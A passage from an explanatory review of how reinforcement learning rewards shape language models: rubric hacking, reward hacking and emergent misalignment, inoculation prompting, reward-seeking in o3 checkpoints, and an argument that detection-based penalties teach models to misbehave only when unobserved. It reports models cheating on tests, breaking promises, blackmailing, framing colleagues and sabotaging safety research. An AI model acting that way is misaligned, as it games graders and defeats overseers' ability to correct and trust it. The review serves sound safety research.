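A failure clause describes something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while changing the weights or shortening the responses recovered almost nothing. This is some of the best evidence that adding up the criterion scores is itself harmful, and that a different scalar reward can reduce the harm.

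Still, no trained policy in the table came close to the untrained model's 54.1. The paper attributes the remaining loss to adding up the groups. But the single overall grade, which involved no addition, did no better, nor did a version that merged all the criteria into one group. Much of the loss must therefore have another cause.

The version with one group also gave all eight responses the same reward about two-thirds of the time, which leaves little training signal for GRPO. Using several groups preserves some credit for partial success.

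The effect also depends on the task. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, where judges without a rubric also preferred the trained policy.

Yang and colleagues propose *rubric dropout*, which ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every response to a prompt. The method is meant to make easy criteria less reliable as targets. Many rubrics contain generic items such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt with the same template. Late in their runs without rubric dropout, responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

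Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. A method that puts more weight on the criteria that best separate a group's responses scored 27.0% in medicine, also below the ordinary run. The gains from adaptive weights might therefore not survive longer training, though each result comes from a single run.

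### Failures that come from missing criteria

A policy can also exploit what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the untrained model with those from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and concision by 2.91.

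The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, and less than 9% was on correctness or on avoiding something. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. With these weights, padding a response with relevant-looking material raises the score, and little lowers it when some of that material is wrong. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train with a more balanced rubric. Refinement on strong pairs may not fix the imbalance, because it can add more criteria that reward mentioning something, as with the urgent imaging.

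Negative criteria are only a partial remedy because, when scores are summed, a policy can offset a penalty by adding more material. A failure clause prevents this within its group. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, recommending a needless high-risk test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8. Training with the clauses, however, raised appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

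Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested a length penalty. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the penalty cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts rose from 29.6% to 31.4%. That gain is too small to be certain, and the test cut off responses at about 4,000 characters, which disadvantaged long ones. Shorter responses can still omit the key decision, as the experiment with half the response limit showed.

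A *veto criterion* cancels the reward when a response uses a known trick. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the pass/fail score of every such criterion, so one violation makes it zero. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a milder version for image generation. A detected trick cancels any positive preference reward, but avoiding the trick earns nothing, because points for avoidance would give the policy a new score to exploit.

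Vetoes only work against tricks that someone has noticed, so some developers update the rubric during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to write research reports, argues that fixed rubrics can't adapt to what the policy discovers or how its behaviour changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) have a model compare responses from the current policy with those from a reference policy and turn the differences into new criteria. They report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on tests that included AlpacaEval and GPQA.

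## Observations of complex behaviour learned from simple rewards

Some models trained only on scores have clearly developed behaviour that depends on reasons, so training on scores can produce it. It is harder to tell what else these models learned, because a policy can earn the same scores for good or bad reasons, and the difference may appear only after training.

### Reasoning habits from right and wrong answers

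The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it with rewards for accuracy and format. It used no worked examples and did not reward the quality of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% using the model's most common answer across repeated attempts. The model's responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked earlier steps and tried other approaches.

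A good solver has to judge from context which steps look doubtful and need checking. Nobody told the model why checking helps. Presumably, responses that included checks were right more often, so they received positive advantages more often.

DeepSeek overstates its case when it attributes the longer reasoning entirely to the model's own adaptation, because it prompted the model to reason before answering. At step 8,200 of 10,400, it also doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. In the published example of an "aha moment", the model interrupts some algebra with "Wait, wait" and starts again, but then squares both sides of the equation just as it had the first time. Words that express doubt therefore don't always lead to a useful check, but when Kim and colleagues penalised them in another model, its accuracy fell, so they probably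 help in general.

Researchers have since disputed how much of this behaviour was new. Some argue that base models already check and revise their work occasionally, and that the reward only makes them do it more. This is plausible because a policy gradient can reinforce only what the policy writes, and R1-Zero's base model already solved about one AIME problem in six. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which a strategy that is common at the start gets more chances to earn reward. If the habit was already there, R1-Zero is weaker evidence that a scalar reward can create complex behaviour, but still good evidence that it can make a model use that behaviour much more.

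R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its accuracy reward could teach any habit that led to correct answers, but it did nothing to discourage these faults. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

Traits such as honesty are a harder test, because they often don't help a model get the right answer. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI improved behaviour on a broad range of alignment tests by using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment on an open 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, using 100 steps of GRPO with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts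 per prompt. The traits improved in areas outside the training data, and the model became more resistant to prompts telling it to play a harmful character. Results were much weaker on other models, which they attribute to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

This is more direct evidence against the claim that models can't learn higher-order behaviour from scores, because GRPO gave each response only one advantage. But a model that had learned what graders of character prefer might also do well on these tests.

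### One reward, two lessons

Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found that what a model learns from a reward can depend on how the prompt describes the rewarded act. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow fault produces broadly harmful behaviour. The broader misalignment largely disappeared when the training prompt said that the cheating was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, even though the models still cheated.

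Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that honest solutions would fail. The prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. In some runs it also stated that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". After GRPO training, they tested whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence, and used an automated auditor to look for other misbehaviour.

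Models trained without the extra sentence became more misaligned as they learned to cheat. Models trained with it also cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. The researchers ran each version five times, so a single lucky run can't explain the difference.

Both versions used the same reward function and rewarded the same kind of act, but the act was cheating in one version and allowed by the prompt in the other. A policy-gradient update depends on the prompt, including its description of the cheating, as well as on the response. The same advantage can therefore move the parameters in different directions. When the prompt allows the act, the update strengthens whatever makes the model follow instructions rather than whatever makes it cheat against them.

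The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate meaning, because the prompt also affects what the model writes. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation can make a model start cheating sooner, so the two policies don't learn from identical responses. The experiment also doesn't show that written feedback would have taught a better lesson, because the missing information came from the prompt and training still used a scalar reward. The reward was also wrong, since the model received it for cheating. In their control runs, the same environment without the loopholes did not produce the misalignment.

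Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got less consistent results at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, which reliably learned to cheat when the prompt described how. Some then became more misaligned, but others hardly changed. Inoculation prompts had no clear benefit, and models trained with these prompts were the most misaligned on two of the tests. However, they tried each prompt in only one run, on the smallest model, with a setting that they later found tended to produce less misalignment. Jose and Stastny's repeated runs are better evidence about inoculation prompts, though they too used only one model.

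### Whether the meaning does the work

Inoculation might work simply because the model learns to cheat only when a certain sentence is in the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with a sentence that encouraged a loophole used the loophole nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the models almost stopped using the loophole. This is consistent with the sentence having given the cheating a different meaning, but also with it having become a trigger.

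*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by training a model to imitate solutions that cheat. Instructions that encouraged cheating reduced how much the model cheated later, while four unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the instruction's content matters. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed prompt. It also cites a finding that sentences resembling an inoculation prompt can trigger the bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite, which suggests that the model has learned the prompt's form as well as its meaning. According to the same paper, inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, though Anthropic has used it to train Claude models.

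Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the meaning in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents, such as articles and essays, describing reward hacking as a way to help developers find and repair weaknesses. This method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, aims to make a model treat a claim as true. It seemed to work, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

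After reinforcement learning, however, these models were more misaligned than those trained without the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the five ordinary cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of the difference came from the documents, which had raised misalignment on the blackmail test before reinforcement learning.

Models that learned to cheat also adopted particular ethical positions when documents linked those positions to reward hacking. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association like this is easier than overriding an existing one, such as the association between cheating and bad character. A model can therefore give the right reason when asked and still learn something different from the reward.

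### Learning to please the grader

A policy can also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. This is *reward-seeking*, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from reward hacking. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a reward. A language model that decides not to fake a test because the grader would probably detect it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

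Scores can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one with the intended goal when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. If the first copy finishes the task at the expense of honesty more often than the second, the model gives the grader more weight than the leadership.

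The reversal is necessary because, when the researchers gave a model documents about only one authority, it tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

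| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The 9% figure is striking because documents describing a grader that preferred honesty made the model keep its word, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern.

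The researchers also used neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, which have nothing to do with honesty. They measured the gap as

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_1 - \operatorname{logit} R_2, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

Here $R_1$ is how often the model makes a choice when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it, and $R_2$ is how often it makes the same choice when their preferences are reversed. The logarithm keeps the gap from shrinking just because a rate is already near 0 or 100%. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps for pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less, so greater responsiveness to documents in general doesn't alone explain the growth.

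The method also produced sensible results on models with known habits. Another group had trained an OpenAI model to cheat on programming tests, and its average shift towards the grader on one coding choice was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Still, the o3 result comes from a single run, and the increase was small or uncertain on some tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have influenced it as intended. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous in this way, because they had to revise their own documents many times before the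 method worked reliably.

In theory, training on more kinds of task should produce more reward-seeking. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind can benefit from all 1,000. If they come from 100 kinds, each such trick can benefit from only about 10, while a habit of working out what the grader checks can still benefit from all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help test such arguments.

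Honesty and careful work are also useful in many environments, provided that graders reward them, so training in varied environments doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over good character. Reward-seeking has an advantage because it also earns reward where the grader is wrong.

### Reasons that no grader sees

The information missing in these studies is the model's motive, whereas a weighted sum loses the judge's individual verdicts. A written critique could have kept the judge's reason for failing the bicarbonate dose. But if the judge reads only the response, neither its score nor its critique can include the model's reason for recommending that dose.

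In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on visible actions and their results, which covers almost every reward used for language models. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying. He argues that because graders always miss some misconduct, a sufficiently powerful learner will end up avoiding only getting caught.

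Suppose a policy has 100 chances to gain one point by breaking a rule, and the grader detects the violation in 90 of them and deducts 10 points each time.

| Policy | Gains | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always breaks it | 100 | −900 | −800 |
| Breaks it only when undetectable | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A larger penalty doesn't change which policy ranks first. A better grader reduces the third policy's lead, but the lead disappears only if the grader catches every violation. The same grader would miss the same ten violations if it wrote a critique.

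One reply is that developers can set traps that tempt the model to misbehave, and punish it when it does. Byrnes answers that a prisoner who is caught escaping a few times learns to avoid getting caught, and would still leave if the guards were gone. Another reply is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody can tell", so the model should learn it first. He points out that game-playing systems easily learn such exceptions, like avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

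Byrnes's argument is weakest where it moves from the policy with the highest reward to the policy that training produces. He accepts that reinforcement learning often fails to find the best strategy, so the argument isn't conclusive. He also aims it mainly at future systems that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. Today's language models get most of theirs from predicting text, which includes many examples of good conduct. He thinks they probably haven't reached the kind of scheming he fears, although those trained on verifiable rewards have often lied and cheated. The o3 results fit his argument fairly well, but the versions tested had received no safety training, so the results are weak evidence of how well such training would work.

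Even if Byrnes is right, replacing numbers with text wouldn't solve the problem. He would prefer a reward that also depends on what is happening inside the model, as he believes some human social instincts do, and that reward could still be a single number. Some of the information needed for such a reward may be available. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where the model never mentioned a grader.

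### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared training on correct actions with training on the reasons for them. The aim was to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Most of the training data in the table consisted of similar dilemmas, but in the advice data a user faces the dilemma and Claude advises them.

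| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with ethical reasoning | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

In the second and third rows, the researchers kept only examples in which the model had avoided the bad action. The difference must therefore come from something else in the responses, probably the explanations. The advice data is even stronger evidence because it worked with far fewer tokens and did not resemble the test. A model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour.

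The last row is a reason for caution. To produce the best advice, Claude rewrote each response while looking at the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of Claude's intended character. Without this rewrite, most of the benefit disappeared, even though the first drafts also came from a model told to follow the constitution. The rewrite probably improved the judgement as well as the explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasons contributed on their own.

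The table also doesn't test reasons against grades, because the model in every row learned by imitating complete responses. Kutasov and colleagues mention that they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, to similar effect. This is plausible, because the explanations were part of the response and a judge could reward good ones. If so, a scalar reward can also teach a model to give reasons, though imitating good examples might teach it faster.

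Giving a model reasons for good behaviour may be most useful before reinforcement learning begins. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, they followed training on constitutional documents with reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, and the improvement from the documents lasted and grew.

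Jose and Stastny's documents had the opposite result, perhaps because they described cheating as good conduct, which contradicted what the model had already learned. Anthropic's documents described good conduct and the later rewards supported it, whereas Jose and Stastny's later training rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward it.
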